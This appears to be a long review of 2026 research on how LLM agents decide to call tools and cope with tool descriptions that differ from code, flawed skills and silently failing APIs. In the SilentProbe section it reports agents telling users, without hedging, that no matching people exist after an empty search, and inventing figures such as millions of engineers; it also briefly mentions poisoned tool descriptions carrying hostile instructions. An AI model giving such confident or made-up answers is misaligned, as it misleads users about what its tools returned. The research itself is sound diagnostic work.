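A model's tendency to call a tool can differ from its need for one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a model as needing a tool for a task if it failed when forced to answer without one. The tasks included arithmetic, from simple sums to trillion-scale calculations, and factual questions, from the capital of France to facts about invented entities. A linear probe predicted need before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

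The models' behaviour was much less discriminating. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also cut calls on hard tasks, where the models needed the tools.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used a stricter standard and counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They gave four small models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The table shows the share of questions on which each model either called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed.

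| Language model | Arithmetic, needless call | Arithmetic, missed call | Factual, needless call | Factual, missed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict whether the tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the two models they traced case by case, the need probe was right in most of the mismatches between need and action, and the model acted against it. In the late layers at the last token, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so moving a hidden state along one would barely change the other's score. The directions were also nearly perpendicular in Llama-3.1-70B. They call the overall pattern a knowing-doing gap.

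The probe's results don't establish that the models know their own limits. The researchers got their labels by running each model repeatedly, and a probe trained on them could simply learn that long multiplications tend to go wrong. Consistent with this, the signal was weaker for factual questions, whose difficulty is harder to judge from their wording. The perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Steering along the action direction did change the models' decisions, but Cheng and colleagues describe their evidence on need as only correlational. It is also hardly a mistake for a model to call a free calculator when it doesn't need one.

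The signal is useful for deciding when to call a tool, whatever it represents. When Cheng and colleagues forced Qwen3-8B to follow the need probe, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Sun and colleagues used a gentler method, starting the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needed a tool. This cut calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Asking the models directly whether they needed a tool worked badly. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a tool for any of the factual questions.

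Okcu and colleagues offer a more general way to measure a gap between belief and action, in terms of lost value:

R = maxₐ E[V(a)] − E[V(aₜ)]

V(a) is the value of the position that action a leads to, and aₜ is the action the model took. The averages run over the positions the agent might be in, weighted by the probabilities that a probe decodes from the model's hidden state. R is zero if the model took the best action given those probabilities. In the grid, R fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the probes located the agent less accurately afterwards. The values are uncertain because Okcu and colleagues inferred them from the model's moves, and before reasoning they predicted new moves correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Applying the same measure to tools would require a probe for what the model expects each call to do.

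### What the tool will do

No such probe is known. The closest is a risk probe that Tatsat and Shater (2026) built for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B in *Beyond the Black Box*. They used keywords to sort recorded tool calls into three risk tiers. Low risk mostly meant reading data, medium risk meant limited writing, and high risk included logging in, sending messages and running dangerous commands. The probe predicted the next call's tier from the model's internal features.

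The probe classified a call's risk correctly 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but most calls were low-risk, and always answering "low" would have scored about 89% and 87%. It still detected some signal, identifying 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma. In Gemma, its strongest features concerned passwords and logging in, which suggests that it was partly recognising the subject of the request, much as the sentence encoder recognised weather questions. A request can be about passwords without the model expecting the call to change anything. Tatsat and Shater tested whether removing features changed the probe's output, but not whether it changed the model's actions.

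A convincing test would keep the request and the tool's name fixed and change only the effect given in the description. For example, one description of `delete_dataset` could say that it keeps a backup, and another that it doesn't. If a probe could distinguish the two cases for tools outside its training data, the model would be encoding something about the effect. Steering the model along the probe's direction could then show whether the expected effect influences the decision to delete. The probe would still show only what the model expects the tool to do, and that expectation could be wrong.

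## How descriptions come to differ from what tools do

An agent can read a tool's description correctly and still expect the wrong thing if the description doesn't match the code. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues published a study of 2,214 MCP servers that precisely defines this description-code inconsistency and estimates how common it is.

### The definition and its seven kinds

Shi and colleagues separate a tool's function, written Φ, from its effects on the environment, written Ψ. The claimed function and effects are the ones a reader would infer from the tool's name, schema and text. The actual ones are what the code carries out. A tool is inconsistent if

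Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

That is, either the two functions differ, or the code has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose. The condition on effects covers only undisclosed ones, so a tool still passes if its description mentions a log file that the code never writes. This makes sense because expecting an effect that doesn't happen rarely harms an agent. It can be harmful when the missing effect is a protective step such as a backup, but describing a backup that the code doesn't make would presumably count as a difference in function.

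A tool can also be consistent with a description that leaves out something the agent needs to know. Code that deletes a dataset and keeps no backup is consistent with "Deletes a dataset and all its records." Code that also deleted linked tables would not be.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the seven kinds of inconsistency with variations on a file-search tool. The first four kinds concern the tool's function, and the last three concern its side effects.

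| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name." | Searches cloud storage too and merges the results |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
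| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

Some of these differences would be much harder for an agent to discover than others. The tool whose description overclaims returns an ordinary list of results, so the agent may tell the user that a file isn't in the cloud when the tool never searched there. The three side effects may not appear in the result at all.

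The kinds overlap. A tool that searches cloud storage without disclosing it also sends the user's query off the machine, so it could equally count as a data leak. Ambiguity fits the formula poorly because a vague description doesn't give a definite function to compare with the code. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) sorts similar problems in skills into over-promised, conflicting and under-promised documentation.

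### Asking the same question twice

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to examine 19,200 tools without running them. It finds where a server registers its tools and extracts each tool's name, schema and text. It then collects the tool's code, following calls from the main function into the project's other functions up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions.

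DCIChecker prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, twice with the description and the code, once to check whether they agree and once to check whether they conflict. If both prompts produce the same verdict, including the same kind of mismatch, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to give the model both lines of reasoning and get a final decision.

The procedure asks about both agreement and conflict because the wording of the question sways the model's answer. Shi and colleagues checked 400 tools by hand and found 197 real mismatches. The question about agreement, used alone, caught only 47.21% of them. The question about conflict caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no real mismatch. The full procedure reached a precision of 96.00% (the share of flagged tools that had a real mismatch) and a recall of 97.46% (the share of real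 mismatches that it flagged). It needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

That recall is probably too high for the full collection. The 400 tools were 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and five of those it passed were mismatches. In the full collection, it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If it missed mismatches there at the same rate, it overlooked about 380 of them, and its recall was closer to 83%. Five misses are too few for a precise estimate, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 68% to 94%. The equal split doesn't affect the precision, so most of the tools that DCIChecker flagged are inconsistent, and the total is more likely too low than too high.

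DCIChecker is also worse at catching ambiguous descriptions than other kinds. On an artificial test set with 40 examples of each kind, it caught 26 of the ambiguous descriptions and at least 38 of every other kind.

### How common mismatches are

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93%), or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a description to compare with the code. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool, and about 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools. How many flagged tools an agent encounters therefore depends heavily on which servers it connects to.

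Overclaiming was the most common kind of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases. Mismatches of function, including overclaiming, made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the other 24.8%. For roughly 470 tools, or 2.5% of the total, the main problem was a side effect that the agent couldn't have learned about from the description. Other tools had such an effect as a secondary problem.

The 11.3% of tools without a description may reflect how Python servers work. The Python software kit for MCP can take a tool's description from the function's docstring, a note that programmers write at the top of a function. If the programmer leaves out the docstring, the agent receives only the tool's name and schema. Almost no descriptions were missing in a different sample. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those published through npm, the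 package registry for JavaScript. Only 195 started, but 2,759 of their 2,766 tools had a description.

The earlier study *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,240 servers. It used language models to summarise what each server's code did and what its README and manifest files described, then measured how well the summaries matched. The match was between 40% and 80% for 1,079 servers and below 40% for another 314, which together make up 13.6% of the servers. This estimate is close to Shi and colleagues' figure but measures something different.

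Li and colleagues counted servers, while Shi and colleagues' 9.93% is a share of tools. Li and colleagues also ignored overclaiming, where a description promises a feature the tool lacks, because they were looking for hidden behaviour. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt Li and colleagues' method and ran it on their own hand-checked sample, it found 90 of the 197 mismatches.

The choice of text matters even more for agents. A README is mostly for the person who installs a server, whereas the language model gets the descriptions of the individual tools. Li and colleagues give the example of longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage service, whose documentation omits the functions `submit_order` and `cancel_order`. The omission could badly mislead someone deciding whether to install the server, but if the server registers those functions as tools, an agent will see both names in its tool list.

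In Li and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars had a match below 80%, compared with 13.6% of the least popular group. Large projects probably have more functions than anyone lists in a README. Matches below 40% were rarer among the popular servers, with only two of the 105 scoring that low.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) examined fewer tools more closely, auditing the simulated ones used to test agents. For most of these tools, they turned the documentation into precise rules, called the tool and compared the environment's state before and after. In AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks used to test Tool-Guard, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change their environment's state did not behave as documented.

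| Study | What it counts | Text compared with the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tools with a mismatch | Tool's name, schema and text | 1,907 of 19,200 (9.93%) |
| Shi and colleagues | Servers with at least one such tool | Tool's name, schema and text | 775 of 2,214 (35.0%) |
| Li and colleagues | Servers with a match below 80% | README and manifest files | 1,393 of 10,240 (13.6%) |
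| Bellibatlu and colleagues | State-changing tools in AgentDojo | Documentation shown to the agent | At least 5 of 25 |

In their 10,831 servers, Wang and colleagues counted 931 cases of undeclared behaviour and 572 of described behaviour that didn't exist, whereas Shi and colleagues' emphasis on overclaiming would suggest the opposite order. Descriptions gave the wrong meaning for a parameter much more often, in 3,449 cases. For example, a tool might take a time limit in milliseconds when its description gives the unit as seconds. The agent would then pick the right tool and fill in a valid number, but get a result it didn't intend.

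Hasan and colleagues found flaws in 97.1% of the tool descriptions they examined, but a flawed description can be short and unhelpful without being false.

### Three tools and their code

The most worrying of Shi and colleagues' examples is a tool that submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description says, "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution," but the code sends the order straight to the exchange. An agent that trusts this description will act as if it were only proposing a trade, and it has less reason to be careful because it expects the user to catch a bad order.

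Many other tools lack a confirmation step, though their descriptions don't promise one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When Neither Side Confirms* that 90% of destructive MCP tools have no server-side confirmation. Some server developers leave confirmation to the user's application, so a user of the order tool might still see a prompt in some applications. But 16 of the 25 open-source applications that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default. A better description would explain that confirmation can depend on the application. Kraken, another exchange, tells users that its server asks for approval of every order, but sends no prompt to applications that can't display one.

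A second tool has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", where OCR means recognising text in images. Its code uploads the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read the description as a claim that the conversion happens locally, although "local" could refer only to where the file is. Either way, the description doesn't mention the upload, so an agent handling a confidential contract would have no warning that the contract would leave the machine.

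The third tool is described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates. This is the most complete mismatch of the three and probably the least dangerous. The function is named `query_exchange_rates` and takes two currency codes, so if the server passes on that name and schema, the agent can see something is wrong before calling the tool. If it calls the tool anyway, it gets back exchange rates, which are hard to mistake for a forecast.

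Shi and colleagues found these cases by inspecting code by hand, without running the tools against live systems. The code shows that each of the five consequences they list could happen: failed tasks, unexpected actions, unnoticed load on a system, loss of privacy and openings for attackers. They didn't measure how often these consequences occur or how often agents call such tools. In the prevalence figures, a tool that nobody uses also counts as much as one that agents call thousands of times a day.

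### Where the mismatches come from

One obvious cause is stale text, where a developer changes the code and forgets the description. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed the MCP registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% of servers ever rewrote their descriptions. That fits the explanation without proving it, since a description needs no rewriting if the code hasn't changed. (Changes to a tool that an agent already knows cause further problems of their own.)

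AI coding agents may be adding to the backlog of outdated documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 sets of code changes proposed by AI agents. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. These omissions tended to persist. When an agent had changed a file without updating documentation, a later change to that file included a documentation update within 90 days only 24% of the time, compared with 48% when the earlier change had included one.

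This evidence is somewhat indirect. Many code changes need no new documentation, and De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable figure for human programmers. They also counted only separate documentation files. A docstring sits inside the code file, so an agent could have updated a tool's description correctly and still counted among the 63.2%.

Some descriptions were never accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest that many overclaimed descriptions list features a developer intended to build. Bellibatlu and colleagues found an unfinished tool in tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The tool cancels a flight reservation without releasing the seats. A line in the program's log reads "Seats release not implemented!!!", but the agent never sees the log.

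Another tau2-bench tool adds data to a phone line. According to its documentation, the line must be active, but a programmer had turned off the code that checks this. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80. An agent relying on the documented rule would expect an error and might not check the line first.

Ordinary bugs can also make a tool's behavior differ from its description. AgentDojo has a banking tool for editing a scheduled payment, with a parameter that sets whether the payment repeats. The code acts on this parameter only when its value is true. An agent can make a payment recurring but can't use the parameter to stop it recurring, and the tool reports an update in both cases. The documentation describes what the programmer meant the code to do.

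Developers also leave things out. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65.19% covered only the basic function, while 7.00% included any security information. Wang and colleagues counted 773 cases in which descriptions omitted side effects, and called the general habit "code-first, description-last". A programmer who has just written the code knows what it does and may not realise that the agent doesn't.

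Hasan and colleagues show how an agent can fall back on a default when a tool's description omits a detail. Their example is the stock-price tool whose muddled limitations section lowered GPT-4.1's scores. Under its original description, the agent is to use either a period, such as one month or five years, or a start and end date, but the description doesn't list the two dates as parameters or give their format. In their scenario, users ask about a particular month and the agent uses the period instead, downloading several years of prices, which makes the answers slower and more expensive. Naming the two date parameters and their format fixes the problem.

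Habits like these may affect a whole server. Shi and colleagues found that, in servers with more than one inconsistent tool, 66% of the inconsistent tools had their server's most common kind of mismatch. They suspect that shared templates and documentation styles are the cause. If so, one bad description is a reason to distrust the others on the same server, and a developer who corrects the template could fix several descriptions at once.

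A developer can also create a mismatch on purpose, to make a tool look safer or more capable than it is. Such a description may contain no instructions, unlike the poisoned descriptions that Tool-Guard is meant to stop, which contain hostile instructions and can still match the tool's code exactly. Shi and colleagues avoid attributing intent to any developer, and the code alone rarely shows whether a mismatch was deliberate. In one of their examples, a tool should only repeat a message back to the agent, but its code adds a secret key from the server's settings. The line that adds the key could be a trap, or somebody could have written it while testing and forgotten to remove it.

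## What agents do when a specification is wrong or incomplete

Shi and colleagues estimate that about one MCP tool in ten is inconsistent with its description. To test how agents respond to wrong or incomplete specifications, researchers have repaired errors in skills, sent real services values that they don't accept, and removed parts of tools' documentation. Agents often recovered when something they could see contradicted the specification, but almost never when a call failed but returned a normal-looking result.

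### Repairing 49 skills

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, published in October 2026, examines 575 skills, 488 from GitHub and 87 from a benchmark. The researchers looked for places where a skill's instructions, scripts and settings contradicted one another or the environment they run in. An audit program proposed candidates, and the researchers confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies by hand. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one. For example, a skill for drawing charts with the D3 software library calls for version 6 in one place and version 7.9.0 in another. It also tells the agent to sort the data before plotting it, but its own example script doesn't.

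The researchers then chose 49 of the inconsistencies from GitHub skills and built a task around each one:

1. They wrote a realistic request whose most direct solution runs through the flawed part of the skill.
2. They made the input large enough that working around the skill would take more effort than using it.
3. They made a repaired copy of the skill, changing as little as possible and giving away nothing about the solution.
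4. They wrote a program to check the agent's output.

Three language models attempted each task three times with no skill, three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired copy. The score is the share of checks that the output passed, from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Original skill | Repaired skill | Gain from repair | No skill | Tasks better / worse / same after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
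| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.136 | 0.534 | 30 / 9 / 10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.085 | 0.498 | 26 / 14 / 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.023 | 0.689 | 13 / 6 / 30 |

None of these three models is a frontier model, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. All three did much better with a flawed skill than with none, so an agent that refused to use any skill containing an error would have done worse overall. Repairs also lowered performance on some tasks. Part of that is probably random variation, but the worst cases were concentrated in a few tasks, which suggests that some of the edits led agents to take a worse approach.

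The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the models differed mainly in what they did afterwards. The researchers counted an agent as following an error into failure if the flawed behaviour reached its output and the related check failed with the original skill but passed with the repaired one. Haiku did this in 30% of runs, Qwen in 24% and DeepSeek in 12%. They counted an agent as recovering if it triggered the flaw but still passed the related checks. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of runs, Haiku in 27% and Qwen in 22%. On average, an agent spent 12.3 turns, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path before correcting itself.

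Repair raised scores by 0.366 points on average in runs where the agent had followed the error, and by almost nothing in most others. The definition partly produces this contrast, because a run counts as following the error only if the repaired run passes a check that the original failed. More informatively, the loss from following an error was about the same for every model, between 0.35 and 0.39 points. Stronger models followed errors less often but lost about as much when they did. It is uncertain whether Haiku or Qwen followed errors more often, since another way of handling duplicate runs gives them 34 and 35 such failures, respectively, instead of 44 and 35.

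### Why the number of errors predicts harm poorly

An error in a skill does harm only if the task leads the agent to it, the agent acts on it and nothing later corrects the result. Each of the 49 tasks targeted one error, yet repairing it left DeepSeek's score unchanged on 30 of them. This is indirect evidence about whether the number of errors in a skill matters, because the researchers never compared skills with many errors to skills with few. They also designed the tasks to trigger the errors, so 30% is not an estimate of how often Haiku would fail in ordinary use.

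The number of inconsistencies in a skill also depends on its size, and neither the total nor the rate per line shows which skill is safer. Among the GitHub skills, those with scripts or other resources averaged 4.06 inconsistencies, compared with 1.24 for those with only documentation. Per thousand lines, the documentation-only skills had more, at 6.17 compared with 0.98.

The kind of error better predicts whether an agent will follow it into failure. Over-promised documentation, which describes a feature or behaviour the code lacks, accounted for 41 of the 97 runs in which an agent followed an error and failed. Haiku followed such errors half the time and DeepSeek 22% of the time, both well above their overall rates. When the documentation and code directly contradicted each other, agents recovered in 13 of 18 runs. An agent that reads both has evidence that one of them is wrong, but a missing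 feature may go unnoticed until somebody checks the output.

Skills can also do harm without containing any error. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, on the same tasks with different skills or none. They confirmed 125 cases in which the agent failed with one skill but succeeded with another or without any. Only two of these involved a skill that plainly didn't apply to the task. In 86, the skill was on topic but led the agent to get a required part of the work wrong, leave it out or run out of budget before finishing it. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100. Dong and colleagues searched for failures and judged each from single runs, so their cases illustrate how skills mislead a strong model but don't show how often.

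In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on office tasks with and without automatically written skills. The skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Tank and Nama traced the causes of the 81 successes lost on questions about financial documents. In 59 of them, the agent followed the skill's procedure and misread something it had read correctly without the skill, such as which table or year to use. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, but the skills' short descriptions seem to have changed its behaviour. Each task was run only once per condition, so some of the changes in both directions are due to chance.

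A skill based on poor evidence can be worse than no skill. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested skills written from records of earlier attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time without a skill, 75% with skills drawn from five successful attempts and 52% with skills drawn from five failed ones. On all three benchmarks, both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with skills drawn only from failures than with no skill. Stronger models recovered more often in the 49-task experiment, but bad skills still made these two strong models less successful.

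### A search for vice presidents that finds none

An agent can usually read a skill's scripts to see what they do, but with a remote service it has only the description and the response. In *SilentProbe* (September 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues studied what happens when an agent sends a commercial service a sensible value that the service doesn't accept. They reached the services through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs under one account, and they disclose their affiliation with Monid as a competing interest.

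Their opening example is a people-search service. These four calls differ only in how they write the job level and the number of employees:

| Job level | Employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four calls returned a success code and no error. The service accepts `vp` but not `vice_president`, and its schema describes the job level only as a string. An agent that wrote `vice_president` would see a valid search with no matches. The third row shows a worse failure, because the range needs a comma and the service ignored `51-200`, returning vice presidents at companies of every size. The result looks normal, but most of the people in it work at companies the user didn't ask about.

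The same thing happens with MCP tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report for an MCP server in which a misleading description of a filter led to calls that silently returned every record instead of only the matching ones.

A single response can't reveal such a failure, so Li and colleagues compared three calls for each parameter:

- **C** leaves the parameter out.
- **A** includes it with a value known to be valid.
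- **B** includes it with an altered value of the kind a language model might write, such as a synonym, a different separator or a plural.

The test compared three queries by the number of results and the identities of the first five. Query A used the correct form of the filter, B used a variant, and C had no filter. If the service rejects B, it has failed visibly. If B matches A, the service has interpreted the variant correctly. If B is empty and A isn't, the service has failed silently. If B matches C, it has silently dropped the filter. Any other result means that it has silently reinterpreted the value. For the employee range, A found 28,417 people while B and C both found 160,884, so the service dropped the filter.

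The researchers excluded cases where A matched C, because the parameter then has no visible effect on the query and the test can't detect a dropped filter. They also ran C twice to measure how much the results varied between identical runs. After these and other exclusions, 71 parameters from 27 vendors remained, with 219 altered values.

### Rules that software can check

Bad values were more likely to fail silently when the developer had published the rule only in prose. In those cases, the call failed silently 44 times out of 61. When the schema expressed the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of accepted values, the altered value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. Both counts exclude values that the service interpreted correctly.

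The perfect score came almost entirely from Monid's validator, which checks every request against the schema before passing it on. The validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, and those requests never reached the vendors. The experiment therefore shows that a validator catches violations of the rules in a schema, and that vendors often mishandle the invalid requests that get past it. Adding a rule to a schema may not help an agent that calls a vendor directly if no software enforces the rule. The finding also favours services like Monid's, although Li and colleagues published a record of every call so that others can check their results. The 61 prose-only cases cluster by vendor and parameter, so 72% is a rough guide to how often such rules fail silently elsewhere.

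Validators also produced more useful errors than vendors did. All 113 rejections by Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and listed its accepted values, which an agent can use to correct its call. All 14 rejections by vendors gave the same generic notice of invalid input, so the agent has to guess what to change.

Li and colleagues audited 2,501 public API documents, containing 721,320 parameters, to estimate how often APIs rely on prose to state their rules. Only 7.5% of parameters listed their accepted values in the schema, and 15.2% had any rule that software could check. Many of the others need no rule; a search box, for example, should accept any text. But 40.1% of the documents stated at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema. Sets of accepted values appeared only in prose for just 0.3% of parameters in the public documents and 2.4% among the services on Monid.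 The public documents may understate the problem for agents, because programs generate many of them from source code and copy the accepted values automatically, while people often write tool descriptions by hand.

### What the agents did with an empty result

Li and colleagues next gave twelve language models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The twelve included models from Anthropic and Google, along with Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large, Nova Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. None of those last five is among the strongest models of late 2026. The harness sent each call to the live service.

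The models did well when the description listed the accepted values. Asked for "catch-all" email domains, they wrote the service's term, `accept_all`, in 22 of 23 attempts. For two fully documented parameters, they failed silently in 9 of 178 attempts. For the department parameter, whose description gives a single example, "e.g. 'executive'", they failed in 88 of 88. The service accepts at least 17 other departments, but `engineering`, `human_resources` and `customer_service` all return zero people, which no model could have predicted from the description.

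To see what the agents would tell users, the researchers let them continue for up to four turns and recorded their final answers. In 94 runs the agent ended with an empty result. A separate language model, which didn't see the calls, classified the answers.

- In 12% of the runs, the agent tried another value before answering. None of these retries found anyone.
- In 41%, it told the user that there were no such people. In 28% of all the runs, it did so without any hedging.
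- In 12%, it made up a number. One agent answered that about 5 to 7 million people work in engineering roles at US companies, although its search had returned nothing.

When the service returned real rows, the agents didn't claim that nobody existed, so the silent failure caused the false statements. The 12% probably understates how often agents suspected a problem, because the researchers counted an agent as noticing only if it retried. One agent identified the fault but didn't retry, and instead told its user that the department value might need to be different.

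Agents that noticed the problem could still fail because they guessed the wrong replacement values. Those looking for information security staff tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, all of which returned zero results. The accepted value was `it`, which isn't a synonym for any of these, so trying more synonyms would not have helped. Another agent, looking for engineers, removed the department filter, got a count of 42.6 million people across all departments, and then tried `technology`. If it had reported that count as the number of engineers, it would have given a false answer instead of an empty one.

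### Listing the accepted values

The repair takes one line of schema. In JSON Schema, the format that MCP uses, a developer can add an `enum`, which is a list of permitted values. Abridged, the department parameter then looks like this:

```json
"department": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'.",
  "enum": ["executive", "hr", "it", "legal", "marketing", "sales"]
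}
```

With the full list of allowed values in place, silent failures on the department parameter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The language model reads the list before writing the call, and a validator can reject any value outside it. Across all the parameters, the models wrote a value outside the list in only 3 of 395 calls, so most of the benefit came from reading the list rather than from the validator. Every model with enough calls to judge improved to zero failures, so the fault was in the interface and a better model wouldn't have fixed it.

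Even with zero silent failures, some of the 89 answers may be wrong. `engineering` isn't among the values that Li and colleagues found the service accepts. An agent asked for engineers must now choose another value from the list, perhaps `it` or `product`, and may get rows for people who aren't engineers. But the list lets the agent see that no value exactly matches the request, and say so.

A small pilot points to the same limit. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave one open language model the same information about its tools as either free text or a schema. Schemas reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls that were wrong for the task. The model completed no tasks in either condition, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help agents complete them.

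Li and colleagues also found a service where the lack of listed values caused no errors. It takes a language and returns nothing for full names such as "English", but the models wrote `en` or `es` every time because those codes are a public standard. A car-search service caused a different error. Its description gives the condition as "used or new", though it also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in 23 of 23 attempts and got 21 plausible rows of the wrong cars. The three-call test can't detect this error because `used` is valid and works as described. Only someone who knows what the user asked for can see the mistake. Adding `cpo` to a list in the schema fixed this error too.

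### Taking documentation away

An earlier paper, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), studied incomplete documentation. The researchers selected 212 ToolBench tasks whose tools all worked, used a language model to fill the gaps in the tools' documentation, and then removed parts of that documentation. They tested nine models, from GPT-4o down to open models with 7 billion parameters, and all nine are now well behind the frontier.

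Removing every description lowered completion rates surprisingly little. GPT-4o's rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and the largest drop for any model was 6.3 points. The tools and parameters kept their names, and a model can guess a lot from a name like `city`. Some of the differences are also noise. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, did worse without parameter descriptions (54.9%) than without any descriptions (56.9%). Xiong and colleagues found that removing parameter descriptions usually hurt performance more than removing descriptions of the tool's function, but a gap of a few points amounts to only a handful of the 212 tasks.

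Another of their experiments is closer to SilentProbe. They cut off the record of a successful run partway and added a bad call with its real result. When the bad call had no arguments, Qwen2.5-72B lost only 0.2 points. When the call had a wrong value in a valid parameter, Qwen2.5-72B lost 13.0 points, almost as many as the 7-billion-parameter version, while GPT-4o lost 2.4. Xiong and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak reasoning, which increasing model size didn't fix. Another possible explanation is that missing arguments are easier to notice because they often produce an error, while a wrong city produces a valid forecast for somewhere else.

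*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) later removed the tools' names as well, replacing them with meaningless ones. It also hid information about the tools' parameters, leaving only a description of what each tool does. GPT-5, then OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-5-mini scored 0 because they kept calling the tools without arguments. The researchers then added a step after each attempt, in which GPT-5 read the record of calls and responses and rewrote the tool descriptions before the agent tried again. After two or three rounds on average, the score rose to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with complete documentation. The responses contained enough information to work out the parameters, but the agents needed a separate step to use it.

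The same method helped much less in a chess game. The agent chose among tools that each suggested a move, and the descriptions left out that some tools played far better than others. Every tool returned a legal move without an error. GPT-5 picked the strongest tool 24.9% of the time without documentation, 29.1% after learning from its games and 100% with full documentation. This measure is strict, since a weaker tool may be good enough to beat a weak opponent, but after learning from its games GPT-5 also still played far worse than it did with full documentation.

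Strong models also fail to look for the information they need. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), models had to call unfamiliar functions to work out what they do. Reasoning errors and too little exploration accounted for over 90% of the failures of the three strongest models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters often accepted a hypothesis that contradicted examples they had already seen.

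Hasan and colleagues found no combination of details that worked best everywhere, and Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *DOCSCHISEL*. They added or removed one kind of information at a time, such as return types or usage examples. A single change moved the success rate by 6.34 points on average. Across GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 of the 17 kinds helped some models and hurt others, though some of these reversals may be due to chance. Stating the conditions under which a tool can be called helped GPT-4o in all three types of office work that Lu and colleagues report in full, but only two of the 14 collections of tools they surveyed included that information.

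### When there is a clue

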